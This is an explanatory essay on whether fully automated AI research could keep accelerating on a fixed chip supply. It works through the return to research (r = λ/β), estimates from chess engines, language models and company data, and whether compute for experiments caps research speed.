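# Can automated research sustain accelerating growth without automated chip and energy production?

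## What would it mean for research labor to feed its own growth?

An automated researcher is an AI system that does the work of a scientist or engineer. It proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results. AI companies already use AI in their own research. This creates a feedback loop, because better AI does more research, which produces better AI. The loop might make progress keep getting faster, or progress might speed up briefly and then slow down. Economists have studied the same question for decades in industries where people do the research, and most of the tools for thinking about it in AI come from that work.

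The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, Good reasoned, this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good's argument is about design, but a design needs hardware to run on. A company can copy an AI researcher about as easily as it copies a file, but each copy occupies chips and draws electricity for as long as it works. The chips come from factories called fabs and the electricity comes from power plants, both of which take years to build. Heavy industry therefore seems to limit the supply of AI research labor.

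### What can be copied and what has to be built

The economist Paul Romer distinguished between rival and non-rival goods. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and non-rival if any number of people can use it at once. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, used the example of a design for a computer disk drive. A firm that wants twice as many drives needs a second factory and a second set of workers, but it does not need to design the drive again. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, made the same point with computer chips. Ten factories can use the same chip design, but each needs its own building, materials and staff.

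Human skill is rival, even though it consists of knowledge. Romer observed that the ability to add is tied to a particular body, and that training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. An AI researcher's skill, by contrast, is software, so a company that has paid once to train it can run as many copies as its chips allow. The skill is in effect non-rival, but the share of a data center that each copy runs on is still rival.

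A second distinction, which matters more for growth over time, is whether an input is accumulable, meaning that more output can turn into more of the input. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that a feedback loop needs accumulable inputs. Machines are accumulable because an economy can use part of its output to make more of them.

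Human labor once fed its own growth too. For most of history, more food supported more people, who farmed more land and also thought of better ways to farm it. As the world's population grew from 200 million to 6.4 billion, each doubling took less time than the one before. The first took about 1,100 years and the last about 40.

That loop no longer runs in rich countries, where extra output makes people richer but does not make families larger. More schooling cannot easily substitute for more researchers. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of researchers who all spend 20 years in education. They are more productive than unschooled workers by a constant amount, and the next generation gets only the same boost from its own 20 years. A rich economy can move more of its people into research, and has done so, but it cannot reinvest its output to keep increasing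 the number of researchers indefinitely.

AI would again make it possible to accumulate research labor, and could do so in two ways. Output can go into more chips, or research can improve software so that existing chips do more work. Fabs and power plants directly limit the first. The second needs no new construction, but it is limited too, because improvements get harder to find.

### How research turns into better software

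The standard description of that limit comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, which modified Romer's model to fit the record of industrial countries. Earlier models implied that an economy with more researchers should grow permanently faster. In fact the number of researchers in the United States rose greatly over the twentieth century, while productivity growth held steady or fell. Applied to AI software, and in the notation of Jones's later work, the equation is

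dS/dt = R^λ · S^(1−β)

Here S is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given amount of compute yields. Algorithms, data and training methods determine it. Compute means the stock of working AI chips, measured by the calculations they can perform. R is research effort, and dS/dt is how fast S is improving at a given moment. The equation leaves out a constant that only sets the units.

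The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. When many researchers work at the same time, some duplicate each other's work or pursue the same idea. If λ is 1, there is no crowding, and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by S gives the percentage growth rate of software efficiency, R^λ · S^(−β). With β at 0.5 and a fixed research staff, software that is four times as efficient improves at half its former percentage rate. Past discoveries still help when β is between 0 and 1, because the same staff makes larger absolute gains as software improves, but those gains grow too slowly to maintain the percentage rate. If β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too. Jones compares that case to fishing in a pond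 with a hundred fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

The return to research, r = λ/β, is the ratio of the two exponents. For software efficiency S to grow at a steady percentage rate, R^λ has to rise in step with S^β, so S doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort R. More generally, r is the number of times a technology doubles when the cumulative research effort on it doubles. This relationship is exact when effort grows at a steady percentage rate. Effort is counted cumulatively because technology builds on all earlier work; 200 people working for a year count for twice as much as 100. With an r of 2, doubling the effort quadruples efficiency, while with an r of 0.5, doubling efficiency takes four times the effort.

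When people do the research, r sets the pace of growth but cannot make growth feed itself. Research effort then depends on the number of researchers and, in the long run, on population, which the economy does not produce. Jones shows that technology therefore ends up growing at λ/β times the population growth rate. If the population stops growing and the share of people doing research doesn't rise, the growth rate of technology falls toward zero, whatever the value of r.

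### Compute times software efficiency

With automated researchers, effort has a different source. In the simplest model the amount of AI research labor, N, is

N = K · S

where K is the compute assigned to research. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for this purpose and its AI needs ten chips to do the work of one researcher.

| | Chips | Chips per researcher | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
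| Starting point | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chips double, software unchanged | 20,000 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Software efficiency doubles, chips unchanged | 10,000 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Both double | 20,000 | 5 | 4,000 |

Research labor can grow faster than the supply of chips if software improves. Its growth rate (N) is the growth rate of compute (K) plus the growth rate of software efficiency (S), so a doubling of either compute or software efficiency doubles research labor. In the third case, research labor doubles without any new chips, and in the last it grows fourfold on twice the hardware. People who doubt that software can grow faster than industry often argue that AI labor runs on chips and so can grow only as fast as the chip supply, but this is true only when software is unchanged.

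The identity simplifies by treating a smarter researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this convention explicit. It counts any improvement as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would. This convention does not settle how many ordinary researchers a brilliant one is worth. The identity also counts only the chips that run the AI researchers, although experiments need chips too.

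### Fading, steady or accelerating

If AI does all the research, then R = N = K · S, and the equation for software progress gives a percentage growth rate of K^λ · S^(λ−β). Better software raises this rate by enlarging the research staff, with strength λ, and lowers it by using up the easier ideas, with strength β. If the stock of chips stays fixed, software growth speeds up when λ is larger than β and slows down when it is smaller.

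Forethought illustrates the contest with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. The hardware can initially run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can therefore run two researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on. The number of papers needed for the next doubling varies.

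| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | Value of r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | about 0.6 | fading growth |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | about 1.7 | self-sustaining acceleration |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. Growth accelerates when the research staff grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. It fades when the difficulty grows faster, even though the staff keeps doubling. Steady growth requires r to be exactly 1, so it is more a dividing line than a likely outcome.

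The fading case also shows the gap in Good's argument. AI researchers design better AI at every step, as Good supposed, but there is no explosion because each improvement takes three times as much work as the last. Besides assuming that machines can design better machines, Good needed a condition on how much work the next improvement takes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make this objection and add a second, that some other necessary input may run short and weaken the loop. Their condition uses elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one percent change in another. Growth accelerates if one percent better algorithms raise the speed of further improvement by more than one percent, counting both the direct effect of past discoveries and the effect through more capable AI. In the simple model those two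 effects are 1−β and λ, and their sum exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β, which is the same as r being greater than 1.

Self-sustaining acceleration means growth whose rate keeps rising while all outside inputs stay fixed. Explosive growth is faster than any exponential and, in the equations, reaches infinity in finite time. In the toy model's accelerating case, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the previous one, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. No real system reaches infinity, and at some point r falls below 1 and the curve bends into an S shape. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a loop can produce only a "growth spurt". For instance, a computing routine that already runs at 50 percent of its possible efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. A spurt could still be very large, but r being above 1 today doesn't guarantee that it will be after ten more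 doublings.

Software progress still matters when r is below 1. Suppose compute grows at a steady rate set by outside factors. The growth rate of software efficiency then settles at r times that of research labor. Since labor growth is compute growth plus software growth, research labor grows at 1/(1−r) times the rate of compute. With r at 0.5 it grows twice as fast as compute, and with r at 0.8 five times as fast. But software only multiplies the growth in compute, so if the supply of chips stops growing, the growth of research labor fades too. With r just below 1, progress could be very fast for years and still depend entirely on chip fabs.

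### Loops that run through hardware

So far we have assumed that the number of chips is fixed or grows independently of AI. But AI can change that number, or what each chip can do. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes these possibilities by which work AI has to take over.

In the software loop, which is the one in the toy model, AI improves AI software, which yields more and better research labor on the same chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design behind better chips and chipmaking processes, and the better chips run more AI. This would mean automating the research departments of companies such as the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML, while people still build and run the fabs. In the production loop, AI and robots also build and run the fabs, power plants and factories, which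 supply more chips and robots.

The economic loop doesn't fit neatly into this order, because it works through money. AI raises revenue or output, which pays for more compute, regardless of who builds it. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loop can describe a whole economy or a single AI company. They consider the single-company version clearly operating already, since a firm with better models earns more and buys more chips. This can happen without robots, as long as suppliers can fill the orders.

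In the identity, the software loop raises S, the other three loops raise K, and N grows with both. Loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone may therefore accelerate together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out this possibility for a whole network of industries.

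## Can better software keep research labor growing on a fixed stock of chips?

A company that automated all of its AI research would immediately gain an enormous staff on the chips it already had. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of that staff at OpenAI, whose chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies now employ. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that AI good enough to replace an expert costs no more to run than today's models.

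This gain happens only once. When every available chip is running AI researchers, their number can grow further only if the software improves. Continued growth therefore depends on how much the researchers improve the software they run on.

### Two paths on the same chips

When AI does all the research and the stock of chips, K, is fixed, research labor doubles whenever software efficiency, S, doubles. S grows at a percentage rate of K^λ · S^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is greater than β, meaning r is above 1. Each doubling of S multiplies that rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

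Suppose there is no crowding (λ = 1) and the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.2, then β is 0.83 and each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the one before. Successive doublings take about 6, 5.3 and 4.8 months, and infinitely many of them fit into about 55 months, when the model diverges. If r is 0.7, then β is 1.43 and each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, so the first three take about 6, 8.1 and 10.9 months. Software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls toward zero.

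| Years after full automation | Research labor if r = 0.7 | Research labor if r = 1 | Research labor if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 16 | 31 |
| 3 | 14 | 64 | 590 |
| 4 | 22 | 256 | 236,000 |

These are illustrations with round numbers, and 236,000 is not a forecast. After one year, research labor in the accelerating case is less than a third larger than in the fading case, but after three years it is more than forty times larger. A company in its first year of full automation would therefore have trouble telling from its own progress which case it was in.

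The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ how strongly. For a given r, the exponent λ−β equals λ · (1 − 1/r), so heavy crowding (a low λ) weakens both the acceleration and the slowdown. If r stays at 1.2 but λ is 0.3, the model takes almost 15 years to diverge instead of four and a half.

### When the supply of chips grows too

In practice, fabs would keep delivering chips while the AI researchers worked. If r is above 1, growth would accelerate even without more chips, but more chips would make it happen sooner. If r is below 1, the chip supply determines growth in the long run.

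Research labor then grows 1/(1−r) times as fast as compute. If new chips add one percent to research labor, the extra labor eventually improves software by r percent, which adds another r percent to research labor. That improves software by a further r² percent, and so on. The total gain in research labor is 1 + r + r² + … percent, which equals 1/(1−r) percent if r is below 1 and has no limit if r is 1 or more.

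If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it doubles about every nine months. With r at 0.5, research labor doubles twice as often, about every four and a half months, and grows 6.25-fold a year. If the fabs slow down and compute doubles only every 18 months, research labor doubles every nine. If the fabs stop delivering chips, growth in research labor fades as in the table's column for r = 0.7, but faster.

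The multiplier can be very large. If r is 0.8 and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, research labor would grow almost a hundredfold a year. Observers would probably call that an explosion, but it would still depend on the output of chip fabs.

### Estimates from human research

No company has yet automated all of its research, so estimates of r are based on research done by people. The usual method compares how fast some kind of software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. If both have long grown at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second.

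Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found in *Estimating Idea Production* that this shortcut can go badly wrong. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured progress by how much less computing time the program needed to play at a given strength, and effort by the number of tests its developers ran. Efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing 23 percent, so dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. But progress was uneven, with a jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. When Erdil and his coauthors fitted the full equation to 255 measurements, allowing for random drift and sudden jumps, they got an r of 0.83, about a third of the shortcut's estimate and on the other side of the threshold.

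For each of four other kinds of software, they had only one average rate of progress, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. They deliberately started with a wide range of plausible values for r, from 0.03 to 37, and updated it using that single observation.

| Software | Data on progress | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 255 measurements | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
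| Linear programming (finding the best allocation under constraints) | efficiency doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (deciding whether a logical formula can be true) | doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

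The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has the weakest basis. Erdil and his coauthors didn't measure the two-year doubling time directly. They inferred it from another paper's remark that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and from the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. The chess estimate has much better data, but it measures effort by counting tests, each of which uses computing time. It therefore doesn't isolate what extra thinking would achieve on a fixed set of machines.

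The three researchers worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives the chess estimate the most weight and treats it as weak evidence against an explosion. It concludes that an r above 1 is plausible for software but that the evidence is not strong. Even the low estimates are high compared with the wider US economy, where the same method gives about 0.25 for productivity.

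Language models matter more here than chess programs. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, using the number of published papers to measure effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90 percent range of 1.07 to 3.2. The low end of that range is just above the threshold.

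Ho and Whitfill put little trust in these numbers. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let signals skip over layers of a neural network and owe much to work on computer vision. The fitted values of λ are also suspect because they are above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, the opposite of crowding. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either exponent. This is reasonable, because data in which effort and progress rise together can determine the ratio much more precisely than either exponent alone.

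They also tried measuring effort inside a company. Each year between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, roughly their shares of spending, these figures give an r of about 0.96. This measure leaves out the academic research that OpenAI drew on. Academic effort probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise r. The calculation also assumes that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up progress.

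So for much the same technology, the estimate of r is just below 1 with a company-level measure of effort and 1.9 with a count of papers. The choice of measure determines which side of the threshold the estimate falls on, and a longer run of the same data would not resolve the disagreement.

### What changes when AI does the work

All these estimates describe people whose supply of chips was growing. For the software loop we need r for AI researchers whose chips are fixed, which could be higher or lower. In its report on the software loop, Forethought first raised the computer vision estimate to between 1 and 4, because that estimate leaves out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past progress may have depended on growing compute.

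A later simulation, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), puts a number on each step.

| Reason for adjusting | Change | r afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
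| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware on which to find easy gains | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Easier ideas run out before full automation arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Some of these steps rest on data, while others are closer to guesses. The factor of 9/16, for example, comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 9 months by Epoch AI's measure, but every 16 months by an OpenAI measure that held performance fixed and so excluded gains available only at larger scales.

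The doubling for capability matters most, because the original estimates measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The computer vision figure describes training efficiency, the compute needed to train a model to a given level. The number of AI researchers that fit on a set of chips depends on how much compute each one needs to run. A company can use better training to build smarter AI researchers rather than more of them, but the estimate then has to include how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Forethought based its factor of 2 on small machine learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without that factor, every later figure in the table halves, and r ends at 0.6 instead of 1.2.

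Forethought also estimated r without any gains in capability and got a value between 1 and 2. But that estimate leaves out the three downward adjustments at the end of the table, so it is less reassuring than it seems. The case for an r above 1 on fixed hardware depends heavily on smarter researchers being worth much more than additional ones. That may well be true, though there is very little data on it. Chan and colleagues point out that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case the true r could be higher than any of these estimates.

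They also give a reason to think that r is lower. Some of the best ideas in AI bring large gains only with a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a lot at large scale but fairly little at small scale. In records from a period of rapid chip growth, such gains are credited to research, although they came partly from the additional chips. A related problem is that experiments use compute as well as labor. Under one assumption Ho and Whitfill consider, a fixed supply of chips cuts all their estimates by two thirds, to below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure how well labor can substitute for the compute used in experiments.

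Forethought's simulation uses a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale around 1.2. About 58 percent of that range lies above 1, which is the source of its "probably (~60%)" for accelerating progress. The percentage therefore restates Forethought's judgment about r and isn't additional evidence. Davidson and colleagues, drawing on the same material, put the chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent. Both figures seem fair, because the evidence puts r near 1 but doesn't establish whether it is above or below.

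### How fast and how far

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to make a simple calculation of how quickly progress would accelerate if r is above 1. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling of software efficiency raises the pace of progress by 31 percent. Better software currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. From that starting rate, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

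This result depends on the questionable value of λ. If r stays the same but λ is 1, reaching the tenfold pace takes almost two years. If λ is 0.6, the value Forethought uses for crowding, it takes about three. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump from adding millions of AI researchers at once.

Forethought's simulation includes that jump. It begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI researchers who think 30 times as fast. Research labor rises 900-fold, but software progress speeds up by a factor of only 2 to 32 (median 8), because of crowding and because compute for experiments stays the same. Forethought based this range partly on a survey in which five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would become 2 to 20 times faster.

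From that point the simulation calculates successive doublings of software on fixed chips. After each doubling it lowers r by a constant amount, so that r reaches zero when software reaches its physical limits. The authors estimate that those limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. The simulation repeats this many times, each time drawing the initial speed-up, r, crowding and the distance to the limits at random from their ranges.

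In about 60 percent of runs, AI advances by more than three years' worth of progress within one year, and in about 20 percent by more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent overall pace, to which the authors assume software and compute contributed equally. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and the first version of ChatGPT. Because the simulation holds compute fixed, all progress has to come from software, so three years of overall progress require six years of software progress.

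The 60 percent can include runs in which the loop does not sustain itself, because the initial jump in speed can be enough to pass the three-year mark. With the median speed-up, software would improve eight times as fast as before. A year at that pace, with no acceleration, would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. Fitting ten years of progress into one is harder, and at the median speed-up it requires acceleration.

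The authors tested two changes to the model. In the first, the AI researchers use part of their gains to shorten training runs, because training each new generation of AI now takes months and could slow the loop. The results barely change. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually in the years before full automation. This raises the chance of ten years of progress within one year to about 30 percent, mainly because the simulation then starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. Neither change tests the assumed ranges, and the authors say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The distance to the limits is the least certain, since it depends on guesses about how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain.

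Because r falls with every doubling, even a run that starts above the threshold eventually drops below it. With the median values, r falls from 1.2 to 1 one sixth of the way to the limits, when training efficiency has improved about 70-fold. After that, research labor on fixed chips grows more and more slowly. The multiplier on new chips also shrinks until, as r approaches zero, research labor grows no faster than the chip supply.

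## Does the need for experiments tie research to the supply of chips?

Automated AI research uses chips both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments. Nobody can reliably tell from a description whether a new training method will work, so researchers test it by training models.

Suppose the company with 10,000 research chips splits them evenly. Half run 500 AI researchers, at ten chips each, and the other half give each researcher ten chips for experiments. After ten doublings of software efficiency, the first 5,000 chips run 512,000 researchers, and about a hundred researchers share each chip used for experiments. Whether research is still speeding up by then depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

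### Why research may have a top speed

Economists usually describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For AI research it is

R = [a · E^ρ + (1−a) · N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *E* is experimental compute and *N* is research labor, both relative to today's level. *R* is the combined research effort that drives software progress. The weight on compute, *a*, is between 0 and 1. At today's mix of compute and labor, a 1% increase in *E* raises *R* by *a*%.

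The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If labor becomes one percent cheaper relative to compute, a cost-minimizing company will use σ percent more labor per unit of compute. When σ is zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

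When ρ is negative, the term N^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows. Research effort then approaches but never exceeds a^(1/ρ) · E, however many researchers there are. With equal weights and today's experimental compute, that ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | σ | Effort with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With a million times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
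| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

A ceiling on effort also ends the software loop. Near the ceiling, extra AI researchers add almost nothing, so software improves as it would with a fixed human staff, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. With no crowding, a β of 1 and a ρ of −0.4, software growth is back to its old rate by the time efficiency has doubled two and a half times, a 5.7-fold gain. If ρ is −0.2 instead, this takes five doublings.

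Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for explosive growth with a fixed supply of chips. If σ is above 1, the return to research, r, must exceed 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, r times labor's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. This is the case in which Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r fell by two thirds. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers alone could then set off an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

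Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100. Epoch AI had used one of these estimates, a σ of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing, to argue that a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved even tenfold. That σ corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 5.7, so the conclusion follows from the estimate, but an AI laboratory may work quite differently from a factory.

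### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research. They assembled 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff responded to prices. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that decade, so companies should have bought much more of it per employee if it can replace researchers, and only a little more if it can't.

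The first version uses labor and raw compute as inputs and gives an estimated σ of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labor and experiments would be close to perfect complements.

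The same behavior can support both answers, depending on whether the input is measured in calculations or experiments. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow a thousandfold, so an experiment at the scale of the largest models costs a hundred times more. Suppose also that the company spends a growing share of its budget on chips. It is shifting toward an input that got cheaper if we count calculations, as firms do when inputs are substitutes, but if we count experiments, it is spending more on an input that got more expensive, presumably because it cannot do without it.

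The gap between the versions persists when Whitfill and Wu change the sample or the method.

| Sample or method | Company-years | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only, with the best wage data | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
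| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

In the fifth row, a different way of pricing compute moves the raw-compute estimate from well above 1 to slightly below it. Whitfill and Wu understate this change when they describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout.

The data have other weaknesses. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Some wages come from financial statements and others from job postings and salary websites, and matching companies to the chips they used took guesswork. The most serious problem is that there are no yearly figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year.

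A wrong but constant ratio would not affect the results, because the method relies on changes. But a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments, one of the two inputs in the second version, never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second version's estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the second version accounts for 98 percent of the variation.

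The ratio may well be wrong too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate, by Josh You, that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. The disagreement could be partly about definitions, since this estimate counts all training that did not directly shape a released model as experimental. Other researchers found similar shares at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of research models. With the compute it uses for experiments, a company at 90 percent could repeat its final training runs nine times, or run 900 experiments at one percent of their size. Companies evidently want many experiments, but the share of compute they use for them doesn't show how well they would manage with fewer.

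Whitfill and Wu give one argument for each version. The raw-compute version rests on better data. But if it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed σ, and it changed σ completely. This is a good reason to distrust the raw-compute version but a weaker reason to trust the other, because both could be wrong. The panel is too small and relies too much on guesses to settle much, but it does show that the dispute depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

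### Can better researchers manage with fewer experiments?

Forethought's note makes the most detailed case against a hard limit. It first gives reasons to distrust estimates borrowed from other industries. Those estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while the software loop would multiply labor by many thousands. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms need years to reorganize production around a newly abundant input. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganize their work in days or weeks.

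Estimates from factories also cover only the effect of adding workers, whereas automated research would bring smarter workers too. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. With ρ at −0.4, even unlimited labor could achieve a speedup of only 5.7 times, so either the researchers overrate talent or that value of ρ is too low for AI.

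Researchers with unlimited time could get more out of a fixed stock of chips by running smaller experiments, designing them better, choosing among them more carefully, stopping failures early and tuning all of the experiments' code. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea at a thousandth of the scale. Based on what these measures could achieve and on conversations with AI researchers, Forethought judges a top speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. It therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This range is an informed guess about the top speed, converted into a value of ρ, so a skeptic who finds a top speed of six believable has no reason to accept it.

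More efficient software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, both inputs to the CES function double. Research effort then doubles for any value of σ, because poor substitution between the inputs limits research only when one falls behind the other. In that case, the loop needs only an r above 1 to sustain accelerating growth.

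The skeptic can answer that only experiments close to the scale of the largest models matter. Better algorithms do not allow more of these experiments, because they make the experiments and the largest training run more powerful by the same factor. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a fair point about the world as a whole, but a leading company may have kept up its own number of experiments by spending more.

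Forethought's other reply is that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. Whitfill and Wu's second version includes a term for this. If results at a thousandth of full scale carry over to the largest models, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. This advantage must keep growing to affect whether the loop sustains itself, so AI researchers would have to become steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Nobody has measured whether they are improving in this way.

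### Are labor and compute in balance today?

The ceilings in the table also depend on where the curve starts. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, multiplying research labor by 900 makes research about 4.8 times as fast, but dividing it by 900 makes research about 190 times slower. For both figures to be right, today's companies would have to be almost exactly at the point where extra labor stops mattering. A company with the same chips but only one slow researcher could fit the same curve to its own position. It would conclude that no number of geniuses could make its research even six times as fast, but the progress of real AI companies would prove that wrong.

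Experimental compute has grown much faster than research staff. If the two were strong complements, labor would by now be the scarce input and more chips would be nearly worthless. Companies keep buying chips, which also suggests that compute and labor are not strong complements.

Neither point is decisive, because companies choose their own mix of researchers and chips. They pay very high salaries for leading researchers and also compete for chips, which suggests that neither input is currently a hard limit. The number of near-frontier experiments at each company has not grown as much as raw compute, because the largest training runs have grown too. The historical argument is therefore strong evidence against a low σ between labor and raw compute, but much weaker evidence against a low σ between labor and frontier experiments.

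The equal weights are questionable too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when a company minimizes its costs, an input's weight equals its share of spending. If compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, as it does in the OpenAI figures used for Ho and Whitfill's company-level estimate, the ceiling drops from 5.7 to 2.8 at a ρ of −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at −0.2.

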